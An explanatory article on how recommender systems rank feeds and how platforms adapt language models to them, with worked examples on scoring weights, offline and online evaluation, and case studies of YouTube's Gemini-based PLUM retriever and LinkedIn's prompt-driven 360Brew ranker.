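# Recommender systems built on general-purpose language models: control and evaluation

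## How feeds are ranked and where language models enter

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a very large stock to show a particular person. Such systems pick the videos on YouTube's home screen, the order of posts on Facebook and X, the jobs that LinkedIn suggests and the films on Netflix's front page. Companies have run them on the web since the late 1990s, and for most of that time built each one for a single task, using records of what earlier users had clicked, watched or bought. Several large platforms now start from a language model, the kind of general-purpose text model that runs a chatbot, and adapt that one model to many screens.

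### Retrieval, ranking and the score

Running a platform's most accurate model on every item would take too much computation, so platforms work in stages. Retrieval uses fast calculations to narrow the items to a list of candidates. On YouTube, it cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Ranking then uses a slower, better model to score the candidates and sorts them by score. An item that retrieval drops never reaches this stage, even if the ranker would have scored it highly. Sanjabi and Firooz (2025), in *360Brew*, a report on a LinkedIn model, therefore say that retrieval should mainly avoid missing good items, while ranking should also keep bad ones off the screen. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers, add two lighter steps. Moderation beforehand removes items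 that break the platform's rules, and a final adjustment stops one account or topic from filling the page.

On many social platforms the score is a weighted sum. A model estimates how likely this user is to like, answer or share this post, and the ranker computes:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

The numbers marked w are scoring weights, which people choose. They are different from model parameters, the far more numerous values inside a neural network that training sets automatically. Small changes to scoring weights can reorder a feed. According to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's reconstruction in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. For example, a news post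 might have a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare, while a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare. If a like counts 1, the old reshare weight gives the news post a score of 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.40 and the photo 0.23. The new weight gives them about 0.12 and 0.20, so the photo moves above the news post although no prediction has changed.

### Behaviour and the embedding table

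The predictions come from logs of past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the method as asking how similar users reacted to similar posts, and says it relies on behaviour because there is so much data. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, at 20 seconds a video and skipping half of them, leaves more than half a million records. Users provide only a tiny fraction as many ratings and survey answers.

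To learn from such records, a model must represent each item with numbers, but an item's ID is an arbitrary label that contains no information about the item. Engineers therefore give each ID its own row in a table. The row, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict who clicks what. Videos with the same audience end up with similar rows, even if nobody recorded what the videos were about.

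The tables work well but grow very large. *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, cites an advertising model with up to 3.2 trillion parameters. Over 98% of them are in embedding tables that need more than five terabytes of memory. Meta still uses this approach, and *Mosaic* (2026) describes tables of hundreds of gigabytes in the company's current systems. A row is uninformative until people have interacted with its item, which is a problem for newly uploaded videos. Engineers call this cold start. Rows also don't transfer between tasks. As Sanjabi and Firooz point out, a model that has learned to rank a feed this way cannot be switched to ranking jobs.

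### Four uses of a language model

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It generates whole passages by adding each new token to the input and predicting again. The input text is called the prompt. Most current models use a network design called the transformer, in which the calculation for each token can draw on all the earlier ones. Because the training text covers so many subjects, the trained model's parameters hold a good deal of information about films, employers, places and trades. The model can therefore relate a new job advertisement to a person's work history from the wording alone, before anyone has clicked on the advertisement.

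Here, a base model is a general-purpose language model before it is adapted for recommendation. An instance is one recommender that a company makes from a base model for one task or screen, through further training, a prompt, or both. Many systems that companies describe using language-model terms are not built on a base model.

Baidu's advertising ranker is one of these. *GRAB* (2026) describes a network that treats a user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words, and that learns from Baidu's own logs. Versions in a size comparison had between 6.5 and 11.3 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. X's ranker is another, by xAI's description. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the notes that accompany the published code, engineers ported the transformer implementation from Grok-1, an earlier language model. A ranker that borrows only the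 architecture gets a way of processing sequences but nothing that a language model learned from text, and it has no prompt for anyone to edit.

A company can instead keep the base model's parameters and continue training them, usually in two steps. The first, continued pre-training, is next-token prediction on the platform's own data, without a specific task. The second, fine-tuning, uses examples of one task. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) did both for YouTube in *PLUM*, after giving each video a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens computed from its content so that similar videos share tokens. Their reason is that unadapted language models lag on recommendation, even with small public datasets, because they have never seen the platform's users or catalogue.

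Prompting describes the task in words and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A toy prompt in *360Brew* lists a member's current job, the jobs the member has applied for and those only viewed, followed by a question about whether the member will apply for a new one. The software uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer as the score. The prompt also includes an instruction to give 30% weight to the fit between profile and job and 70% to past activity. Nothing in the mechanism enforces these weights, so only testing could show how closely the output follows them. LinkedIn's engineers had also trained the base model further on company data, so 360Brew combines prompting with retraining. Running a large model over many candidates takes a lot of computation, which *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) gives as a reason to avoid prompting when the catalogue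 is large.

The lightest use of a language model keeps the existing recommender and has the model label items for it or reorder its output. Yan's *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs* describes how the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise poor matches between people and vacancies. At 6.7 seconds a judgment, the model was too slow for live use, so the team trained a small classifier on its labels and used that as a filter. In emails inviting people to apply, the filter raised applications by 4.13% and cut unsubscribes by 4.97%. Re-ranking, which reorders a feed that another system has already produced, cannot recover anything that system left out.

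### Who can change a feed

These arrangements put the means of control in different places. Seven points recur across platforms.

| Control point | What a change there does | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Alters which past behaviour the model imitates | Platform engineers; users supply the behaviour without choosing its use |
| Objective | Alters the quantity that training or tuning increases | Executives and product teams |
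| Scoring weights | Rebalances predicted actions without retraining | Ranking engineers |
| Prompt | Redescribes the task in words | Platform staff, or the developer of an outside tool |
| Filters | Removes or demotes items whatever their score | Policy and moderation staff |
| User instructions | Follows, mutes, "see less" buttons, written requests | The user, within the options on offer |
| Outside inspection | Exposes the other settings to challenge | Regulators, auditors and researchers, so far as law or the platform gives them access |

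*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four meanings of the claim that a platform maximises some objective. The objective may be a company-wide target such as daily users, a team's target over six to twelve months, the figures that decide whether a new feature launches, or the terms inside the ranking score. These objectives can conflict. For example, a team may launch a change because clicks rose over two weeks, while the company's target is the number of people still using the app next year.

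Scoring weights are the easiest setting to publish, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose them. They also describe rankers that replace the fixed weighted sum with a neural network. Engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns to predict that value. Disclosing only the final formula would then leave out the human judgment involved in assigning those values. Cunningham and colleagues report that few users give instructions through the controls platforms provide, though the signals from those who do are informative.

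### Testing a recommender

Engineers usually test a new recommender on logged behaviour first (offline evaluation) and then on live users. In an invented example, a video service runs recommender A, and its engineers have built an alternative, B. Last week one viewer clicked five videos. The engineers give both recommenders the data from before that week and ask each for ten videos for her. Recall@10 is the share of her clicked videos that appear among the ten. A's list contains four of the five, so its recall@10 is 0.8, and B's contains two, so its recall@10 is 0.4.

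B looks much worse on those figures because A chose what she saw last week, and she could click only on what A displayed. Suppose the catalogue held ten videos she would have clicked had she seen them, and A displayed only five of them. B's list includes two of those five and all five that she never saw, while A's list includes four of the five she saw and none of the others. Measured against all ten, recall is 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. The offline test counted the five unseen videos in B's list as errors because the log had no clicks on them.

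Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times items appeared. Measuring it fairly for version B requires live users. An online test, or A/B test, randomly assigns people to version A or version B. For example, if each version shows ten videos to each of 1,000 viewers, and A gets 400 clicks while B gets 500, their click-through rates are 4% and 5%.

| | Recall@10, from the log | Recall@10, all ten videos she would click | Click-through rate, online test |
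|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 400/10,000 = 4% |
| B | 2/5 = 0.4 | 7/10 = 0.7 | 500/10,000 = 5% |

A company's log records how users responded to what its old system, A, showed them, but not how they would have responded to a new system, B. Statisticians can partly correct for this by reweighting the log. If B would show a certain video with probability 0.2 and A showed it with probability 0.05, each logged click on it counts 0.2/0.05 = 4 times in the estimate for B. The correction fails for anything A never showed, since there are no clicks to multiply. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the choice of what A displays as a design problem, in which the log may need to cover a broad range of items while the firm wants users to have a good experience in the meantime. Screen position also distorts the log, because people overlook items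 low on the page, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) shows that this can bias the reweighted estimates too.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much this matters on real data. They trained 97 configurations of standard recommenders on about 32 million film ratings, ranked them by the usual offline scores, and compared that ranking with one based on fuller judgments from 51 people about which films they wanted to watch. For top-ten lists of films that people were very interested in, the best offline design reached a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65 of every 100 pairs of recommenders, compared with 50 expected by chance. The panel was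 small, and none of the 97 configurations was a language model. But logs have gaps whichever kind of model engineers test on them, and a better offline score is weak evidence by itself that a recommender is better.

Online tests avoid the problem of missing clicks and measure what the company cares about in the short run. Baidu ran *GRAB* on 10% of its main traffic for about a month, and click-through was 3.49% higher than with the previous model. Tests that decide a launch are often shorter, lasting one to two weeks according to Cunningham and colleagues, who also describe a case where such a test would have given the wrong answer. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Moehring and colleagues recommend detecting such delayed effects with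 holdout groups, which are sets of users whom the platform exempts from changes for a year or more.

Even a long test compares one group of users with another. If a new ranking leads creators to make angrier videos, both groups see them, and the comparison shows little or no difference. Narayanan makes the same point about damage to public institutions, which affects everyone, including people who never open the app.

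### Engagement as a stand-in for value

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Platforms optimise for it because they can record it within seconds and link it to a particular item. They cannot trace whether someone will still subscribe next year, or was glad of the evening they spent, to a single video. Engagement also tends to rise with outcomes companies want, such as returning users and advertising income. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses Netflix data, treats the link between engagement and retention as well established, but notes that its own model describes what people choose and does not measure their welfare.

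The proxy can fail because behaviour is ambiguous and leans towards impulse. People comment on posts they dislike and linger over ones that confuse them. A swipe takes little thought, and what a person watches at midnight may differ from their stated preference, meaning what they say they want to see. Defenders of engagement reply that people may flatter themselves in surveys and show their real tastes when they click. Neither surveys nor clicks plainly show what people really want, and Moehring and colleagues accept that quick signals should count where research shows that they predict better.

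Optimising for clicks makes them a worse guide to value. The two may correlate well enough across ordinary items, but a ranker selects the extreme top of the list, where items built to win clicks collect, and creators learn to make more of them. YouTube optimised for click-through rate until 2012. By Narayanan's account, misleading and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, which led the company to switch to watch time. Field experiments on X have directly tested the separate question of how much engagement ranking harms users.

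The proxy remains when a recommender uses a base model. When He and colleagues fine-tune theirs for YouTube, the right answer in each training example is a video that somebody clicked, and a reward formula that engineers wrote by hand determines which clicks the model trains on most. Clicks still define success, as they did for the embedding table, unless the engineers add something else to the reward.

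## YouTube: adapting Gemini to choose videos

Google owns both YouTube and Gemini, a family of general-purpose language models. Around 2023, YouTube's engineers began rebuilding part of their recommender on top of Gemini, according to *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, a conference talk by Tandon (2025), who worked on the project. Tandon calls the result the Large Recommender Model. He and his colleagues published the technical account in October 2025 under the name PLUM. By then YouTube was using PLUM to retrieve candidate videos, both long videos and Shorts, its short vertical ones. A separate ranker still orders the candidates.

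### From a video to a semantic ID

Gemini's vocabulary consists of words and pieces of words, so it has no entries for videos. The team first had the model write search queries and used them to fetch videos, but Tandon says the results weren't good enough. The team then gave each video a semantic ID, which the model can read and generate as it does words.

The software calculates a video's ID from an embedding of its text, pictures and sound, a vector that lies near those of similar videos. A procedure called residual quantisation converts this embedding into a few tokens. Each position in the ID has a codebook, which is a numbered list of vectors. The software finds the vector in the first codebook nearest to the embedding, records its number as the first token, and subtracts that vector from the embedding. It then repeats the process on the remainder with the next codebook, so each token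 corrects the error left by the earlier ones.

This invented example uses two-number embeddings and three codebooks with two entries each. The first codebook contains A1 = (8, 2) and A2 = (1, 9), the second contains B1 = (0, 1) and B2 = (1, −1), and the third contains C1 = (0.2, 0) and C2 = (−0.2, 0.1).

| Video | Embedding | First token, remainder | Second token, remainder | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
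| Volleyball final | (8.2, 3.1) | A1, (0.2, 1.1) | B1, (0.2, 0.1) | C1 |
| Volleyball league match | (7.9, 3.1) | A1, (−0.1, 1.1) | B1, (−0.1, 0.1) | C2 |
| Tennis match | (8.9, 1.2) | A1, (0.9, −0.8) | B2, (−0.1, 0.2) | C2 |
| Cake recipe | (1.2, 9.9) | A2, (0.2, 0.9) | B1, (0.2, −0.1) | C1 |

Adding up the entries for the volleyball final gives (8.2, 3.0), close to the original. The two volleyball videos share their first two tokens, and the tennis match shares only the first with them. The cake recipe's ID also contains B1 and C1, but they mean something different there because they follow A2.

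In PLUM, the first codebook has 2,048 entries and each later one is half the size of the one before. With the eight tokens that Tandon describes, this allows 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18, for a library of some 20 billion videos. The entries are learned during training without human labels, and groupings such as sport and film appeared without anyone specifying them.

The IDs reflect viewing behaviour as well as content, because He and colleagues train the quantiser to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. Leaving out this co-watching signal lowered recall@10 in a retrieval test from 14.4% to 12.6%, close to the 12.3% of their older IDs. The IDs therefore carry information about past viewing before the language model is given any viewing data.

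Semantic IDs are also useful without a language model. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube replaced the separate embedding for each video in its homepage ranker with embeddings for parts of semantic IDs. Overall results stayed level, while click-through on recent videos rose by 0.59% to 1.11%, depending on the videos' age. A new video already has a title and pictures, so its ID is informative before anyone watches it. The ranker reuses none of Gemini's parameters, so its gains on new videos are not evidence for adapting a language model.

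### Continued pre-training

He and colleagues next add the ID tokens to Gemini's vocabulary and continue training it on next-token prediction. Half the examples are watch histories, which list each video's semantic ID followed by the channel name, the share of the video watched, the watch time and the hours since it was watched. The other half connect IDs to language, using sentences that state a video's title or topics, as well as descriptions and captions. Training runs for a million steps of 16 examples each and covers about 260 billion tokens, or roughly 16,000 per example.

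The adapted model can then use video IDs and ordinary language together. In Tandon's demonstration, the prompt lists several video IDs, with text stating that the first video would interest tennis fans because it is about Wimbledon and the second would interest Formula 1 fans because it is about the Spanish Grand Prix. Given another video's ID, the model completes the pattern with technology fans as the audience and AI as the topic.

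Training at this stage uses no reward, so the model learns to imitate what people watched, whether or not they were glad they watched it. Tandon attributes a large majority of watch time to recommendations, so the new model starts out learning largely from the old recommender's choices. YouTube also has to repeat the training every few days or even hours, because missing a new Taylor Swift release matters more for a video service than missing last week's slang does for a chatbot.

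### Fine-tuning on clicks, and the reward

Fine-tuning turns the adapted model into a retriever. The prompt contains recent watches, the video now playing, and details such as the user's age, gender, location and device. The correct answer is the clicked video's ID. For a clicked video v with tokens t₁ to t_L, the loss that training reduces is:

loss = −r(user, v) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(t_L | t₁, …, t_L−1)]

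Each probability also depends on the prompt. The term in brackets is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole ID. If the three tokens of an ID have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the whole ID has probability 0.1 and the term is about −2.3. A click with reward 1 then adds 2.3 to the loss, while a click with reward 0.2 adds 0.46, and training does correspondingly less to make that video more likely. In practice, the engineers save computation by sampling clicks in proportion to r and weighting the sampled clicks equally, which has the same effect on average.

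YouTube's objective enters the loss through the factor r. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give each video a probability proportional to how often people click it multiplied by the average reward of those clicks. Suppose 60% of clicks in some situation go to a gossip clip and 40% to a documentary. If the rewards were equal, the model would learn probabilities of 60% and 40%. If a click on the clip earns 0.2 on average and a click on the documentary 0.9, the products are 0.12 and 0.36, and the model learns 25% and 75%.

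He and colleagues say that the sampling draws on engagement and satisfaction signals, but they don't publish the engineers' formula. Changing the formula works more slowly than changing a ranker's scoring weights, because the change takes effect only as the model trains on newly sampled examples. The reward applies only to videos that people clicked, whereas Netflix and Kuaishou add a further stage of training toward a reward.

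The model recommends videos by generating several IDs at once with beam search, which extends the most probable partial IDs one token at a time and drops the rest. Software then looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the generated IDs don't match any video.

*Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to restrict what the model can generate. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of any token that cannot lead to a permitted ID. If the cake recipe were the only permitted video in the table above, the software would rule out A1 at the first step. In a live test on a home feed of short videos, YouTube used this method to add candidates from a list of about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. Views of such videos rose by 5.1%, and click-through by 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.29%). The same method can enforce regional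 or legal limits. YouTube's staff can change the filter without retraining the model, and it applies regardless of what the model has learned.

### One adaptation, several recommenders

Tandon says the team adapts Gemini once to produce a general YouTube checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained parameters), then makes small custom versions of it for separate tasks and screens. The arrangement in the published papers is slightly different. He and his colleagues compare four model sizes, each starting from its own checkpoint after continued pre-training, so models of different sizes share the IDs and the training method but not the same parameters.

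Two papers from June 2026 describe wider uses of PLUM models. *Token Factory* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) adapts them for both retrieval and ranking. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma et al., 2026) uses one to summarise each user. The model uses the person's history to predict 40 short ID prefixes, each standing for a kind of video they may want over the next day. YouTube's existing rankers take these predictions as extra inputs, and the system now covers all of YouTube's traffic.

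| Task | Model size | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval for long videos and Shorts (He and colleagues) | 900 million active parameters, about 4.2 billion in total | Live |
| Retrieval of recent short videos (Su and colleagues) | 3 billion | Live |
| Homepage retrieval (Chen and colleagues) | 210 million | Live |
| Click prediction for ranking (Chen and colleagues) | 110 million | Offline |
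| Predicting interests for other rankers (Liu and colleagues) | 370 million in each of two halves | Live |

Several of these models are mixtures of experts, networks that send each token through only some of their parts. "Active" parameters are those the network uses for a given token.

All of these are small for language models, because larger ones cost more to serve. Tandon says YouTube cannot run Gemini Pro, one of the larger models, for billions of daily users, so the team worked with Gemini Flash and still smaller versions. Even then the first experiments cost too much, and YouTube launched only after cutting serving costs by more than 95%. As one workaround, the team removed the personal details from the prompt, computed good follow-ups to the most popular videos in advance, and stored them in a table. Liu and colleagues likewise run their model in the background, refreshing each user's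 summary about once a day, so users don't wait for it when they open the app.

Training is a smaller obstacle. The 900-million model trains on about 250 million examples a day and needs less than 55% as much computation as the competing embedding-table retriever, which trains on several billion examples a day.

### The comparison with the old retriever

That competitor was a strong one. It was YouTube's best production retriever, which engineers had been improving for years, and it too used a transformer, though 99.6% of its parameters sat in embedding tables. He and colleagues divide PLUM's result on each measure by the old retriever's:

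| Measure | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Different videos needed to cover 95% of impressions | 2.60 | 13.24 |
| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Watch time per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Share of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |

PLUM drew on a much wider range of videos, especially for Shorts, and people clicked its suggestions more often. For long videos, though, each view lasted 28% less time while covering a larger share of the video, so PLUM was evidently suggesting shorter ones. Multiplying click-through by watch time per view gives the watch time per suggestion shown, which rose by a factor of 1.50 for Shorts but barely changed for long videos (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). Whether PLUM's long-video suggestions were better therefore depends on whether one counts clicks, minutes or completion, and designing the reward formula requires the same choice.

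These ratios don't measure how the suggestions affect users, so He and colleagues ran a live experiment that added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool. The comparison group got the same number of extra candidates from the old retriever, so any advantage for PLUM could not come simply from supplying more candidates.

| Change against the comparison group | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
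| Click-through on the recommendation panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| "Satisfaction" | +0.06% | +0.39% |

The changes are far smaller than the ratios, as expected when a new source is added to many others and the same ranker still chooses among them. An increase of 0.07% means seven more engaged users for every 10,000. That is a lot of people on a service of YouTube's size, but He and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say how long the test ran.

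The PLUM paper doesn't define "satisfaction" either. Li and colleagues define a similar YouTube measure, "satisfied engagement", as a proprietary mixture of prolonged watch time and positive actions such as likes and saves. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as engagement weighted by value, meant to capture satisfaction after watching. Both measure engagement in the sense used here, though perhaps a better kind than raw clicks. If PLUM's measure is built the same way, its rise is not independent evidence that people were happier with what they saw, because the model was trained on clicks selected by similar signals.

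The effects in the 2026 experiments are about the same size. Chen and colleagues' homepage retriever raised "satisfied watch time" by 0.05%, and the number of videos less than a day old that users saw and only this retriever had found rose by 67.1%. Adding Liu and colleagues' interest predictions to the homepage ranker raised watch time by 0.13%. It also let YouTube drop an older user model that trained on roughly 20 times as much data, with no measurable loss on the homepage or the page where people watch videos. Liu and colleagues generally ran their tests for 10 to 14 days, too short to reveal slow changes like the one YouTube saw when it demoted tabloid-style videos. None of these papers measures regret, wellbeing or the effect on what creators make, so they offer no evidence either way about harm from a Gemini-based recommender.

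He and colleagues also tested whether larger models would do better. They trained versions with 110 million, 370 million, 900 million and 3 billion active parameters on seven days of logs from July 2025, and tested them on the eighth day. As the computing budget grew, the 900-million model overtook the smaller ones, but the 3-billion model never overtook it. The largest model was at a disadvantage, however. Every size had the same number of chips, so the 3-billion model had to train in smaller batches, and it got through only 57% of the data, less than half as much as the next largest. The engineers had also set its learning rate by "best guess". The study therefore supports scaling up to 900 million active parameters, but doesn't settle whether going further would help.

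### How much does Gemini contribute?

A company could follow the whole PLUM method without a language model, by starting from random parameters and doing the same training on its own data. He and colleagues tested this with the 900-million design. They trained four versions, with and without Gemini's parameters at the start, and with and without continued pre-training. All four then went through fine-tuning. The scores are recall@10 on the following day's data:

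| Starting point | Fine-tuning only | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini's parameters | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Without continued pre-training, starting from Gemini instead of random weights raises the score from 0.19 to 0.23, a gain of about a fifth. With continued pre-training, the model that started from random weights, and had not been trained on general text, scores 0.27. The one that started from Gemini scores 0.28, or roughly one more correct answer in every 100 cases. Continued pre-training therefore adds 0.08 to the random start and 0.05 to the Gemini start.

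That last difference is also uncertain. The scores are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 0.02, and He and colleagues report no repeat runs. Part of the benefit of continued pre-training comes simply from more training, because those versions had seen 260 billion extra tokens. This doesn't affect the comparison within the right-hand column, where both models had the same YouTube data. Gemini's training evidently made hardly any difference to how well the model picked videos, but it did help the model write about them. When the engineers asked the models to complete a sentence about a video, the Gemini version produced a coherent phrase, while the random-start model, which had learned only a little language from titles and captions, struggled to do so.

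Later work by Liu and colleagues broadly agrees. They found that starting from Gemini raised recall by 3.3% over a random start, and that starting from Gemini and adding continued pre-training raised it by 5.3%. They did not test continued pre-training from a random start, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's advantage would remain if both models had continued pre-training. Their results suggest that continued pre-training matters much less than the PLUM study found. It added about 2% on top of Gemini, whereas PLUM's scores rose by more than a fifth. Both studies used versions of Gemini 1.5, a model family from 2024, and a stronger base model might contribute more.

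*LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (Collins, Ren and colleagues, 2026) follows PLUM closely and extends the comparison. Snapchat's engineers replaced a 13-million-parameter retriever with one based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and Recall@32 rose from 4.62% to 11.11%. A model with the same design that started from random parameters reached 10.77%. Starting from Qwen's pre-trained parameters raised this to 10.98%, and continued pre-training added the rest. About 95% of the improvement therefore came from the larger size and newer network design, neither of which requires pre-training. However, Snapchat's continued pre-training was much lighter than YouTube's. It trained only the embeddings of the new ID tokens on video descriptions and left the rest of the model frozen, so its small effect is little evidence of how much YouTube's version helps.

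There are still reasons to start from Gemini: Google already has the model, and even a small gain in accuracy is worth having at YouTube's scale. A shared vocabulary also lets engineers put ordinary text in the prompt. In a live test, Liu and colleagues added each user's 50 most recent search queries to the watch history, which raised watch time by 0.04% and the number of engaged users by 0.05%. They did not check whether a model without Gemini's knowledge of language could have used the queries just as well. On the published evidence, better video suggestions are a weak reason to use a general-purpose base model once a company has this much data of its own. The stronger reason is that people might be able to talk to the recommender.

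### Losing English

That ability was easy to lose. When an audience member asked how the team preserved the model's general language skills while teaching it video IDs, Tandon said they had struggled with this. In the early projects, the engineers cared mostly about recommendation quality, so they trained heavily on IDs, and with enough of that training "the model forgets to speak English".

This is unsurprising because the fine-tuning loss counts only the tokens of the clicked video's ID. An update that makes those tokens more likely lowers the loss even if it damages the model's ability to write a sentence. Continued pre-training does include text, and He and colleagues used standard benchmarks to track general language ability during it, but fine-tuning comes afterwards.

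Collins and colleagues measured a related loss at Snapchat. They tested whether videos with similar descriptions also had similar ID embeddings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement rose from 0.016 before training to 0.322 after continued pre-training. Fine-tuning on viewing histories then reduced it to 0.167, erasing about half of the gain and leaving it close to the 0.162 of a model that had skipped continued pre-training. This test measures the link between IDs and words, not the ability to write, but in both cases training the model to predict what people watch weakened something it had learned earlier.

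This is a serious obstacle to steering YouTube in words. A model that kept its English could understand a viewer's request for "fewer highlights, more full matches", but the request also has to change which IDs the model generates. Learning this probably requires training examples in which a written request changes the right answer, and a log of clicks doesn't contain any. Tandon said the team was experimenting with steering and with explanations of why a video appeared, and expected to shift training back towards text. One idea was to reserve some experts in a mixture-of-experts model for language. Meta has gone further in letting people steer a feed in words.

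Meanwhile, pressure to cut costs has made the prompts less readable. In the earlier ranking prompts that Chen and colleagues describe, each watch took up 12 tokens, including the ID, the channel name and the watch time. They replaced those 12 tokens with a single "soft token", a vector that a small network computes from the same information and feeds straight into the model. The prompt shrank from 1,536 tokens to 480, training became about three times as fast, and accuracy in predicting clicks stayed the same. Some text remains, such as the candidate video's title, and the prompt could also include a written request. But an engineer or auditor can no longer read a person's history in the prompt. In an upgraded version of their model, Liu and colleagues compress search queries in the same way, so even the words that users typed reach the model as vectors.

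Even a retriever that interpreted every request correctly would control only part of the feed. Its matches would join a pool of candidates from other sources, and a ranker without access to the request would order the whole pool.

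## LinkedIn: one text-prompted model for many ranking tasks

YouTube's engineers added video IDs to Gemini's vocabulary and then trained a separate small model for each task. A small team at LinkedIn tried to avoid both steps. Their model, 360Brew, takes a member's profile, past activity and a candidate item as ordinary text, and predicts what the member will do with the item. Sanjabi and Firooz reported in early 2025 that the team built it in nine months from Mixtral 8x22B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Mistral. They trained it further on profiles, job descriptions, posts and records of behaviour, mostly LinkedIn's own data and only from members outside the European Union. 360Brew has 150 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as YouTube's main PLUM retriever.

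LinkedIn built 360Brew to save engineering work. It had a separate ranker for each task, and a team at least as large as 360Brew's had spent years on each one. Such rankers depend on inputs that engineers design by hand, such as the number of job advertisements a member clicked in the past week. With 360Brew, engineers put the member's history in the prompt and leave the model to find the patterns.

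### A recommender defined by its prompt

The middle column below paraphrases the paper's toy prompt for job suggestions. The right-hand column is an invented version for the feed.

| Part of the prompt | Job suggestions | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Use the profile and past job activity to predict whether the member will apply for, view or dismiss a new job | Use the profile and past feed activity to predict whether the member will like a new post |
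| Profile | Software engineer at Google in Sunnyvale, California | The same |
| History | Applied for an engineering job at Meta in New York; viewed one at AMD in Texas | Liked a post about code review; scrolled past one about leadership |
| Question | Will the member apply for an engineering job at Apple in Seattle? | Will the member like a post about debugging? |

Both columns use the same model parameters, so changing the wording is enough to create a new instance. An engineer could write the feed prompt before the feed had any users, whereas a conventional ranker would first need clicks from the feed to train on. Product designers could write prompts too, which Sanjabi and Firooz count as an advantage. Letting them do so would also shift some control over what LinkedIn recommends from the engineers who train rankers to whoever can edit the prompt.

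### From an answer to a score

At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The software works out 360Brew's score from the logits of the possible answers. With two of them, the usual formula is:

P(yes) = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

Here z is the logit. Suppose one job gets logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", and another gets 1.2 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.82 for the first and 0.57 for the second. The most probable answer is "yes" for both jobs, so ranking them requires the probabilities rather than the written answers.

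A feed needs several predictions for each post, so the software prompts the model separately for the probability of a click, a like and a comment. Ranking engineers can then combine these probabilities using scoring weights, as before, so the prompt replaces only part of the old ranking system.

Small differences between logits affect the ranking, which limits how far engineers can cut costs by storing numbers less precisely. In a 2025 conference talk, Sanjabi and Firooz said that the model's final layer had to use 32-bit numbers because the scores collapsed together with 16 bits. For example, in one common 16-bit format, values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart, so logits of 10.01 and 10.02 both become 10.

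### Does a written weight work?

The toy prompt includes an instruction to weigh profile fit at 30% and past activity at 70%. The model doesn't compute a separate number for each and add them up, so to check the weighting, an experimenter would have to change the inputs and see how the score changes.

One test would be to write four versions of a job advertisement for the same member, varying how well it fits their profile and how well it fits their past activity. The figures below are invented and show the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits.

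| | Poor fit with activity | Good fit with activity |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with profile | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Good fit with profile | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Improving the profile fit adds 1.0 and improving the activity fit adds 2.0, so the profile accounts for a third of the combined effect. That is close to 30%, but might be a coincidence. The experimenter should next change the instruction to 70% and repeat the measurement. If the profile's share stays at a third, the instruction has no effect. A proper test would use thousands of members, several percentages and different wordings. It could show whether the share moves in the right direction and by roughly how much, but it could not confirm exactly 30%, because the share depends on how large a step from "poor" to "good" the experimenter chose for each kind of fit.

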